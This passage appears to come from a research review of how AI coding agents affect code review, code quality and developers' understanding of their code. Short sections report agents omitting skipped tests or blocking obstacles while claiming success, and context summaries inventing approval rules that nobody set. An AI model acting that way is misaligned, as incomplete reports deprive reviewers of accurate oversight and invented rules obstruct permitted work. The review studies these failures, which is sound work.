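| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
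| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stop to ask for information if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Overall, 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-authored code. They relied less on test coverage and more on their own reasoning. Rahman and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of ownership. When a colleague submits a change, the reviewer can usually assume that someone understands it and will answer for it, but the person who requested a change from an agent may never have read it closely.

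*Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) reports similar attitudes from another survey. Reviewers were less willing to accept a revision without further explanation if it came from an AI than if it came from a person, even if it had passed the automated checks. For refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. Experience with code review made no detectable difference. The question about AI code always came second and asked specifically about a human explanation, so these gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship.

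These survey answers seem to conflict with the rising approvals in Yu and colleagues' data. Part of the conflict disappears if reviewers began with high standards for agent code and then relaxed them. They did approve it less often than human code in January 2025. Reviewers may still demand more of agents than of colleagues, but less of agents than they did a year ago. Neither survey asked about change over time.

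But people may also describe how they would like to review code rather than how they do. In the eye-tracking study, participants who said they read AI code more thoroughly had spent more time on it but had not read it more closely by the researchers' measure. The survey respondents may also be unusual. Rahman and colleagues collected about 3,900 email addresses and advertised on LinkedIn but received only 261 responses, and developers with strong views on AI code had the most reason to reply. The survey is good evidence that many reviewers distrust AI code, but not of how they act on that distrust when 20 pull requests are waiting.

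How carefully people review an agent's code may also be a poor guide to how carefully they check its actions along the way, such as the commands it asks permission to run. Anthropic reported that people approve nearly all of these requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that researchers know little about whether people who review code carefully are equally careful with the requests.

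### Fewer questions, more instructions

When reviewers do comment on agent code, their comments differ from those on human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, each attached to a specific piece of changed code. They used a model to sort the opening comments into nine types, then checked a sample by hand and found that their labels closely matched the model's.

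Clarification questions, such as why the author removed a certain line, made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code but only 17% on agent-written code. Comments explaining something to the author were similarly rare in both cases, at 4–6%.

The researchers also recorded whether each comment contained a question, a criticism or a suggestion. When their categories are added up, about 43% of comments on human code contained a question, compared with 23% on agent code. Comments that only made a suggestion accounted for 12% of those on human code and 33% of those on agent code. Reviewers seem to treat the agent less as a colleague who has reasons for its choices and more as a tool that takes instructions.

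Reviewers may have good reason to ask agents fewer questions. An agent's explanation of why it removed a line may be less informative than a colleague's, and its description of the change may already contain the answer. Agents may also get simpler tasks, which raise fewer questions. But reviewers also learn about code they didn't write by asking why. A reviewer who only gives instructions can end up with a good change and still not know how it works.

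Saarland University (2025) reports a similar difference in pair programming. Human pairs asked each other critical questions and tended to examine each other's contributions carefully. Programmers paired with an AI assistant were more likely to accept its suggestions without evaluating them, assuming the code would work.

Zhong and colleagues found that comments on agent code led to longer conversations, by 11.8% on average. This is compatible with the fall in comments that Yu and colleagues found, because Zhong and colleagues studied only changes that had received a comment, which excludes silent approvals. Longer conversations also aren't always deeper. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked the agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, but later said it couldn't create pull requests, and the reviewer spent several more turns establishing what it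 could do.

AI reviewers write a growing share of the comments, and they started more than half of the conversations in the data. Over 95% of their comments were suggested improvements or reports of defects, and hardly any were questions. About 85% of the conversations they started ended with that first comment. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those people suggested.

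| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes suggested | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Adopted | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
| Not adopted | about 11,200 | about 73,400 |

In absolute terms, AI reviewers contributed as many adopted changes as people did, so they are useful. But someone has to read the 73,400 suggestions that were not adopted or learn to ignore them, and a developer who gets used to ignoring an AI reviewer may also ignore it when it is right. In 94% of the few cases where an AI reviewed an agent's code, the reviewer was the same agent that had written it, and it may well overlook the same problems it missed when writing the code.

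### Relying on the agent's own account

A reviewer who doesn't read every line has to rely on a description of the change, which the agent often writes too. In Awan's study, pull request descriptions grew by 76.8% after agents arrived, relative to the control group. This was the only large effect Awan attributes to agents; the improvements in testing were smaller. Awan treats the extra text as documentation by developers, although agents may have written much of it. A longer description can save a reviewer time or take up more of it, and can make a change look better understood than it is.

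Agents' pull request descriptions seem to match the code about as well as people's do. Ghaleb (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people, and measured how similar in meaning each description was to the messages attached to the individual changes in the pull request. Agents scored 0.86 and people 0.88. For the individual messages, agents scored slightly higher, 0.72 to 0.68. However, this kind of score can't detect a problem that both texts leave out.

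Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false claims, which they can check against the code. Suppose the agent building the order-history filter can't find the file of sample orders that the time-zone tests need. It skips those tests, runs the rest, and writes that all tests pass. That is true of the tests it ran, but nothing in the description would prompt a reviewer to look for the ones it skipped.

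In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two of its tests, its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the previous model did. They scored about the same as before on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The tests were designed to provoke such failures, so they don't measure how often a working developer would encounter one. The results suggest that an agent's reports don't automatically become more complete as its code gets better.

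On long tasks, an agent's record of its work can become inaccurate before a reviewer sees the result. When a session becomes too long for the model to process, tools such as Claude Code and Codex have the model summarize its work, discard most of the earlier record, and continue from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions* (2026) tested how often these summaries include permissions or requirements that the record contradicts. In one case, an agent recorded a rejected request as a nonexistent rule that such actions needed approval. The errors appeared in a small share of summaries. The paper also cites OpenAI, which found related problems in 2.15% of one model's summaries during training and 0.27% of another's, with a lower rate after the company improved its training. Even rare errors can matter, because the agent treats its summary as fact and the reviewer usually sees only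 the finished pull request.

The instruction that the person gave the agent is useful for checking the agent's work because the agent didn't write it. In the eye-tracking experiment, the AI label included the supposed instruction, and 14 of the 32 participants used it. Some read it first to find out what the code was for. Others moved back and forth between the instruction and the code to check that they matched, and one asked the author which of the two was wrong. On most teams, the reviewer never sees what the developer typed. A colleague who reviews the order-history filter without seeing the instruction can't know that the developer asked for the customer's time zone and not the server's.

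## What happens to the quality of the code

The harm from lighter review depends on how good the agents' code is. But code can be good in one way and bad in another, and researchers measure some kinds of quality much better than others.

| Kind of quality | Usual measure | Period that most studies cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | Share of tasks whose tests succeed | A single task | Tests miss whatever nobody thought to check |
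| Acceptability | Verdicts from the people who run a project | A single review | Reviewers disagree with one another |
| Defects after release | Reverts and bug reports | Weeks to months | Many faults go unnoticed or unreported |
| Security flaws | Automatic scans and expert checks | A single task | Scans raise false alarms, and serious flaws are rare |
| Complexity and duplication | Automatic analysis of a whole project | About six months | Complexity totals rise as a project grows |
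| Ease of later change | Time another developer needs | One later change | Experiments are expensive, so samples are small |

Test results and code complexity have the most precise figures because software can measure them in thousands of projects at once. But they are only indirect signs of whether a program fails for its users and whether the team can still change it next year. Evidence on defects after release is especially thin, since measures such as the revert rate, which stayed flat at the company that doubled its pull requests, miss many faults.

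### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written pull requests for three well-known Python projects. Nearly all of the pull requests had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the human-validated version of SWE-bench. They came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

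The maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' inconsistency. When they reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%, so METR counted a 34% acceptance rate for a model's changes as 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

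Some of the rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. Newer models did better on style. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 was weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Maintainers seem to accept a larger share of agents' changes in ordinary use. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Watanabe and colleagues in which maintainers merged 84% of agent-written pull requests. The developers using the agents may have corrected or discarded poor work before submitting it, and the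 maintainers may also have been less strict.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI says the tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they may fail a different solution that works equally well. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. But overly strict tests don't seem to explain METR's result. The maintainers in its study also reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 reported problems, and found a valid solution to only one of those problems.

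Newer benchmarks are designed to include what code reviewers care about. *SWE-Gate* (September 2026) takes requirements from real code reviews and checks them separately from whether the code works. Of 644 repairs that worked, 221 (34%) broke at least one of the requirements that came with the task.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode for the same purpose. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers helped create it, and each task took about 40 hours of work. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page explains that the grading combines hidden tests with the maintainers' criteria, such as whether the change follows the project's conventions. A change that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and any other change earns points for each criterion it meets.

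In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Both had scored above 53% on the previous version, whose tasks were smaller. Gemini 4 Argon fell further, from 47.5% to 26.3%. The scores include partial credit, so they aren't the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Still, the results suggest the gap between working code and acceptable code remained in late 2026, at least on large and difficult tasks.

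The tests that agents write for their own changes can be weak evidence that the changes work, too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to fix slow code. More than a third of the fixes changed the project's tests, but only one in nine included a test of speed. In most of the merged fixes, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked. Fixes that came with a test were no more likely to be merged than fixes without one.

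### A short gain in speed and a lasting rise in complexity

A maintainer judges one change at a time, but some problems appear only after many changes. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for such problems in 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's history. Cursor made its agent the default in February 2025, so many of these projects began with an earlier version, which could edit several files at once but worked less independently.

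The comparison group was 1,380 projects without such a file. The researchers chose projects in the same programming language that had been about as likely to adopt Cursor, judging by their age, activity and recent growth. They used difference-in-differences on monthly data up to August 2025.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits. After two months, neither measure was significantly higher than expected. The decline in quality lasted longer. On average after adoption, static-analysis warnings were 30% higher and code complexity 41.6% higher. Duplicated code rose by 7%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

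All three quality measures came from SonarQube, a program that examines code without running it. Its static-analysis warnings mark patterns that often cause trouble, such as using a value that might be missing. The warning total combines possible bugs, security flaws and untidy code, and it includes some false alarms. He et al. treat it as an estimate of how much code someone ought to check, not as a count of bugs.

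The complexity measure, called cognitive complexity, estimates how hard code is for a person to follow. In simple cases, each condition or loop adds one point, plus another for each level of nesting it sits inside. Three separate conditions score three points in total, while three nested inside one another score six (one, two and three).

Suppose the order-history filter handles guest accounts, cancelled orders and time zones in nested conditions. A developer who later adds a price filter must work out which of these conditions apply where they are making the change. They may need longer to find the right place, and a small mistake could affect orders that have nothing to do with price. If the code handled each condition separately, they could probably leave most of it alone.

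Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole project, so they rise when a project grows, even if the new code is as clean as the old. In a second statistical model that accounted for growth, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by 9%. Much of the extra risk therefore seems to come from having more code, and a smaller part from code that is harder to follow than the code in similar projects.

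The second model also implies that a project with 41.6% more complexity adds about 22% fewer lines of code the following month. But complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the whole gain from Cursor, so He and colleagues doubt that complexity fully explains why the extra speed disappeared so quickly.

They think that many developers tried Cursor on tasks that suited it, became frustrated with harder ones, and then used it less. Output did remain higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings. Lines added also understate the work of a team that spends a month simplifying its code.

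The rise in warnings and complexity was larger in projects where the people who had edited Cursor's settings made at least 80% of the commits, which makes Cursor a more likely cause. The median project had only three contributors, though, and a company with compulsory review and a testing team might catch more of these problems early. Many of the comparison projects probably used some AI without leaving a trace, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice rather than the effect of using AI compared with using none.

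### Projects that started with agents or with AI editors

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) uses similar methods to study agents that open pull requests themselves. In 401 projects, an agent was the first AI tool to leave a trace. Another 117 already had settings files for AI editors, such as Cursor or editors with Copilot. Most of the projects adopted agents in mid-2025 and the data end that November, so the results cover the first widely used agents, not those of late 2026.

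| Average change after adoption | Cursor adopters | Agents first | Editors first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Agents increased output only in projects that had no visible AI tool before. The increase also lasted longer than the one from Cursor. Six months after adoption, these projects were still adding at least 49% more lines than expected. This may be because the agents were more useful, or because Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with at least ten agent pull requests. That leaves out teams that tried an agent once and gave up, and those teams would have lowered the average.

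In the projects that started with AI editors, a small early gain disappeared, and by the sixth month commits were about 35% below the expected level. These teams may already have had most of the benefit AI could give them. Their projects were also more popular, with a median of 423 stars compared with 68, and an agent's work may take longer to review and merge in popular projects.

The quality results for this group are less certain than they appear in the table. Agarwal and colleagues found only 73 comparison projects for it, and the rise in warnings could be due to chance. Complexity was already significantly elevated two months before the projects adopted agents, so agents probably didn't cause all of the 43% increase. The researchers acknowledge that some of the projects differed from their comparison group before adoption.

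The evidence is stronger for the agents-first projects, where both warnings and complexity rose significantly. Results also varied between teams. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found smaller increases in agents-first projects that had written instructions for their agents.

### When another developer has to change the code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) timed people changing code, which neither field study did. Their experiment, reported in *Echoes of AI*, ran from October 2024 to January 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

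In the first stage, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. They produced 39 solutions with AI and 37 without it. The AI users mostly worked with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. In the second stage, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

| Result of the second stage | Code first written with AI | Code first written without AI |
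|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend it | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code health afterwards (out of 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Developers' own rating of their productivity (out of 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The code health score drops when code contains patterns that tend to make it hard to read. The score is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works, but it doesn't affect the main result, which is the time developers needed.

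This is evidence against a large maintenance penalty, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median times runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, a delay equal to 22% of the control group's median time. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second stage but had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

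The times are also imprecise, because about half of all participants didn't finish in one sitting and many had to estimate how long they had worked. Two-thirds of the people assigned to the second stage never submitted a working solution. Many of them probably never started, but if some gave up because the code was too confusing, the comparison would leave them out.

A closer look at the code gave mixed results. Developers made an already complicated function worse in 55% of the solutions that started with AI, compared with 31% of the other solutions. But they also removed such complications more often (20% compared with 9%). In the first stage, AI users were more likely to clean up an awkward search function that they had to change, but also to introduce duplicated code.

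Other research also found improvements. Borg and colleagues cite an experiment at ANZ Bank by Chatterjee and colleagues, in which about 100 people solved programming problems. Their code had fewer bugs and fewer signs of poor design when they used Copilot. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) cites a study of agents' fixes for real problems on GitHub. Many of the fixes reduced signs of poor design, but some increased complexity.

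### Why the experiment and the field studies differ

One reason is the amount of code. In the Cursor study, much of the decline in quality came from projects growing faster. In the experiment, everyone built the same feature, and the median AI-assisted solution added 123 lines, compared with 166 without AI, so the next developer typically had no extra code to read. A few participants produced far more, including one who added 10,788 lines, most of them comments, tests and an outside library.

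The experiment also can't show how these effects build up over time, because the second developer made only one change to an application of about 2,500 lines. In a real project, developers may build on the same awkward function dozens of times, and the people who understood the first version may leave. A difference too small to notice in the first change could become a serious problem by the twentieth. The field studies covered only the first months of this process.

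The tools and the way people used them also differed. With completion tools and chat assistants, people see most of the code as they add it, whereas an agent can change many files before anyone looks at them. The results for agents-first projects are therefore more relevant to current practice than the experiment's, but they come from 2025 and their measures of quality are indirect.

The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they appear to. After accounting for project size, the Cursor study found 9% more complexity. If that slowed later work only slightly, an experiment with 75 people would probably have missed the slowdown. Line for line, AI-assisted code may be about as easy to change as other code, but projects that use AI may still become harder to maintain because they contain much more code.

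Neither kind of study covers cases where an agent also makes the later changes. An agent may find complicated code easier to follow than a person does, so the extra complexity might cause fewer problems than older research would predict. He et al. note that existing measures of complexity were designed for human-written code. However, the size and complexity of the projects was one likely reason AI slowed developers down in METR's first trial.

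### Security flaws and rework

The rise in static-analysis warnings is weak evidence about security, because the count combines security flaws with many less serious problems. Controlled experiments test security more directly, but their results are mixed. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite research that found no significant increase in security flaws, while He and colleagues cite conflicting findings on whether developers write more or less secure code with AI. Most of this work used completion tools or chat assistants rather than agents. The tasks were also small, so they could miss flaws that appear only when separate parts of a system interact.

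There is more evidence on how people respond to agents' security-related changes than on how safe those changes are. Li and colleagues cite research in which projects merged agents' security-related pull requests less often and took longer to review them. Reviewers may have found more problems in these changes, or may just have been more careful because a mistake would be serious. If they were more careful, the general decline in comments on agent code may make the most sensitive changes seem riskier than they are.

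Agents can also create risks outside the program itself. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (October 2026) studied pull requests in which agents changed both a program and the files that control how it is built and released. These files can hold permissions to publish new versions, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in them may be able to send malicious code to every user. The paper found such flaws and recommends that projects never merge changes to these files automatically. It also proposes that benchmarks run the release process, because the usual tests can pass even when the release files are broken or unsafe.

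Ordinary faults take time to fix even if someone catches them before release. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe a study in which Xu and colleagues found that AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards. Experienced core developers did most of the extra work. This fits METR's review of the 296 pull requests, since a maintainer who receives a change that works but ignores the project's conventions must either explain what is wrong or fix it themselves.

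Studies that measure only the contributor's time leave out the time maintainers spend on corrections. If an agent saves a contributor an hour and leaves a maintainer with 30 minutes of corrections, the project still saves 30 minutes overall. But the corrections take up the time of one of the few people who know the code well enough to review everyone else's changes.

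## Whether people understand the code they submit

A maintainer has to know a project to correct an agent's change to it, and most people get to know a project by writing code for it. If agents write most of the code, fewer people may be able to make such corrections.

Developers can miss out on two kinds of knowledge when AI writes their code. One is transferable skill, such as how to handle time zones in Python, which they can use in other projects. The other is comprehension of the code they have just submitted, such as where an order-history filter converts a date and what would happen if it skipped that step.

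Researchers can test a skill by giving everyone the same questions, but to test comprehension they have to ask people about their own code, or have them explain it, find faults in it or extend it. A developer can have the skill without understanding the code, or the reverse. An expert in time zones may never have read the agent's filter. A beginner may know their own 50 lines by heart and still be unable to write anything similar for another project.

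### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search.

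Participants had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered concepts, reading code and finding errors. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because minor syntax errors would have affected the scores.

According to Anthropic, which supported the research through a fellowship program, the average score was 50% with AI and 67% without it. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, a gap this large would be unlikely if AI had no effect (p = 0.01).

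The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.738, meaning the gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of the people with it. But the groups overlap enough that, in a random pair with one person from each, the one who had AI would score higher about 30% of the time.

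People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The time limit may also have reduced the measured difference, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI saved a significant amount of time, mainly because those without it struggled with basic Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints to the instructions, which left less routine work for AI to speed up.

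The gap in scores was largest on the questions about finding errors. People without AI had more practice at this, with a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI. Many of their errors came from misusing Trio, so they had to work out how the library behaves before they could continue. Shen and Tamkin think this is how the group without AI learned more. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from the use of AI.

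Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Participants with AI scored lower on average at every level of experience, so the result seems to apply to anyone new to a library, not just to beginners. The participants knew a quiz would follow, which gave them a reason to pay attention, but they were paid the same whatever they scored and had no further use for Trio. Developers who need a library for their job might try harder to learn it.

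### Delegating and asking questions

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the people who had AI and sorted 24 of them into six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
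| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other 12 averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. Developers may be able to use AI without learning less if they ask it to explain things, but these averages don't prove it.

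However, people chose their own way of working. Someone who already understands similar libraries may need to ask about only one unfamiliar concept, while someone who is lost may paste in error after error. They would probably get different scores even if neither had an assistant. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of where the effect is concentrated, and Anthropic says the analysis doesn't show that the patterns caused the scores.

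People who retyped the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it and did no better on the quiz. This comparison has the same weakness, but it suggests that typing out code isn't enough to learn from it.

### Questions about one's own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well 54 computer science students understood the code for a browser game they had built with AI. The game was a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half of the students, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject each edit. The other half used a chatbot that had no access to their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to put the program together themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. No group worked without AI, so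 the experiment compares only two ways of using it.

The students had 50 minutes and didn't know that a test would follow. A language model then wrote 12 questions for each student based on their own code. The students answered without seeing their code, apart from any snippet in the question.

| Question | Correct answers with agent | Correct answers with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
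| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part of the code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Overall, agent users scored more than 0.80 standard deviations lower (p < 0.002), which is conventionally a large effect. When they had to pick their own code out of two snippets, they did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

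People naturally recognize code more easily if they typed it themselves. Agent users also had more to remember, since their main program file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users. Their poor results on the code's purpose are more worrying, because a developer who doesn't know what a function is for will struggle to judge whether an agent has changed the right one.

The agent had no detectable effect on how well students predicted what a change to the code would do. Each student answered only three such questions, so the test could have missed a moderate difference, and Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy. Still, the evidence of harm is weakest for predicting a program's behavior, which is arguably the most useful part of comprehension for someone who has to maintain it.

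*When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) analyzed 5,027 Python files from agents' pull requests and found that more than 90% of the language features in them were basic, much as in code written by people. Unusual or advanced code is therefore probably not the main obstacle to understanding agents' code. A program built from simple parts can still be hard to follow, but most developers who took the time could probably read each part.

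Comprehension also varied with how students reviewed the agent's edits. The six students who sent their next instruction without reviewing the last edits, thereby accepting them automatically, averaged 0.615 on a scale from 0 to 1. The seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 0.777. Both groups were small, and the file-by-file group had also done better on a web programming quiz before the experiment. That group still scored below the chatbot users' average of about 0.84.

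Scores followed a similar pattern when students were grouped by how they worded their instructions. The 25 who copied requirements from the task description averaged 0.654, while the nine who turned them into technical instructions averaged 0.743, although the two groups had scored similarly on the earlier quiz. The six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 0.635, whereas people who asked for explanations in Shen and Tamkin's experiment scored high. The students may have asked because they were already confused. With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

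In both groups, students who had done well on the earlier quiz understood their code better. These students also built more accurate games if they used the chatbot, but not if they used the agent, because nearly all agent users built games that worked well. A teacher or manager who sees only the finished program would therefore find it harder to tell whether an agent user understands the code than whether a chatbot user does.

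### Extending the program without the agent

Balepur and colleagues then gave the students 20 minutes to add a new way to win, color the symbols and create a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot this time, so students who had used the agent could no longer hand the work over to it. They did about as well as the others despite their weaker comprehension.

Agent users had an advantage because their first program usually met more of the requirements. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of that program, agent users did worse than chatbot users. The researchers' statistical model splits the agent's effect on the follow-up task as follows.

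| Part of the effect | Change in accuracy on the follow-up task |
|---|---|
| Starting from a more accurate program | +18 percentage points |
| Understanding that program less well | −20 percentage points |
| Everything else | +6 percentage points |
| Total | +4 percentage points, not statistically significant |

The reversal is weaker evidence than the difference in comprehension. Most agent users had an accurate first program whatever their ability, while chatbot users had to be fairly good programmers to produce one. Comparing students with equally accurate programs therefore means comparing unusually capable chatbot users with ordinary agent users. The researchers adjusted for scores on the earlier quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't capture all of the difference in ability. It is safer to conclude that the agent users' head start didn't lead to a clear advantage on the next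 task, and that weaker comprehension is a likely reason.

In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, developers took about as long to extend AI-assisted code as code written without AI. That result doesn't conflict with this one, because those developers were extending someone else's work and never had an author's knowledge of the code to lose.

### Professionals and larger projects

Both experiments are limited by tasks that took less than an hour, tests given immediately afterwards, and models that were already old when the results came out. Better models could make comprehension worse, because people have less reason to look at code that works the first time, or improve it by writing code that is easier to follow. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people using an agent do less of the work.

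*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment with 35 professional developers, students and academics. Each participant solved one small programming problem alone and another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in both programs and in a ready-made solution to the third problem, and asked the participant to find them.

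| Code | Faults found | Average time searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the assistant | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People knew code they had written with the assistant less well than code they had written alone, but much better than code they had never seen. The assistant cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, but people spent half a minute longer looking for faults and missed about one more fault for every three programs. On a problem this small, the time saved outweighs these drawbacks unless a missed fault has serious consequences.

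The disadvantage could be greater in a large system, where a developer has to know how many parts fit together. It could also shrink over time as people forget what they typed. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in code from the assistant.

Other experiments have mixed results. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites an experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues with 69 students, researchers and professional developers. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but correct answers to questions about the code fell from 100% to 87.5%. Oertel and colleagues summarize two smaller studies that found no clear loss. In one, with 21 people, AI made no major difference to comprehension overall, although some participants did well only while they had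 it. In the other, with 15 people, Copilot improved performance on an existing project but not comprehension. Studies this small can easily miss a moderate effect.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed more experienced people using a newer model on a larger project. Ten developers, with an average of 6.5 years in the profession, had up to two hours and 15 minutes to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines, using GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards they explained how they had worked and how their solution functioned, and models graded their explanation of the solution against the code they had submitted.

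One developer, whose code passed 112 of the 136 tests, scored zero out of 14 for understanding and told the researchers, "I didn't really look at any files." Another developer's code passed only 31 tests, but that developer scored 10 for understanding. The other eight developers were either above the group's median on both measures or below it on both.

The four who did well on both measures spent only 1.5% of their time reading code. They spent about a quarter of their time watching the agent work, and they tried out the running application more than the others. It therefore seems possible to explain how a solution works without reading much of its code. However, Qiao and colleagues asked only for the main mechanism, not for details that might matter when something breaks. Their study had no comparison group, and they describe the results as patterns in a small sample.

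### Skills people lose and skills they never gain

*Agents That Teach* (2026) describes skill atrophy as the gradual decline of abilities that people stop practicing. It raises a concern, also held by some of Anthropic's staff, that developers who ask an agent for a fix miss what they would have learned by finding it themselves.

The paper cites Shen and Tamkin's result in support. But their experiment showed that people learned less of something new over about half an hour, which is different from losing a skill they already had. To show atrophy, researchers would need to test developers without AI, let some of them rely on agents for months, and then test everyone again.

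The longer studies of developers don't measure how well they understand their code. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) examined two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote substantially more code and also deleted more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time, but asked how they experienced the tools instead of testing their knowledge. The concern that experienced developers are losing their skills is therefore based mostly on their own accounts, such as those of Anthropic's staff.

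Comparisons of ordinary work with and without AI are also hard to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

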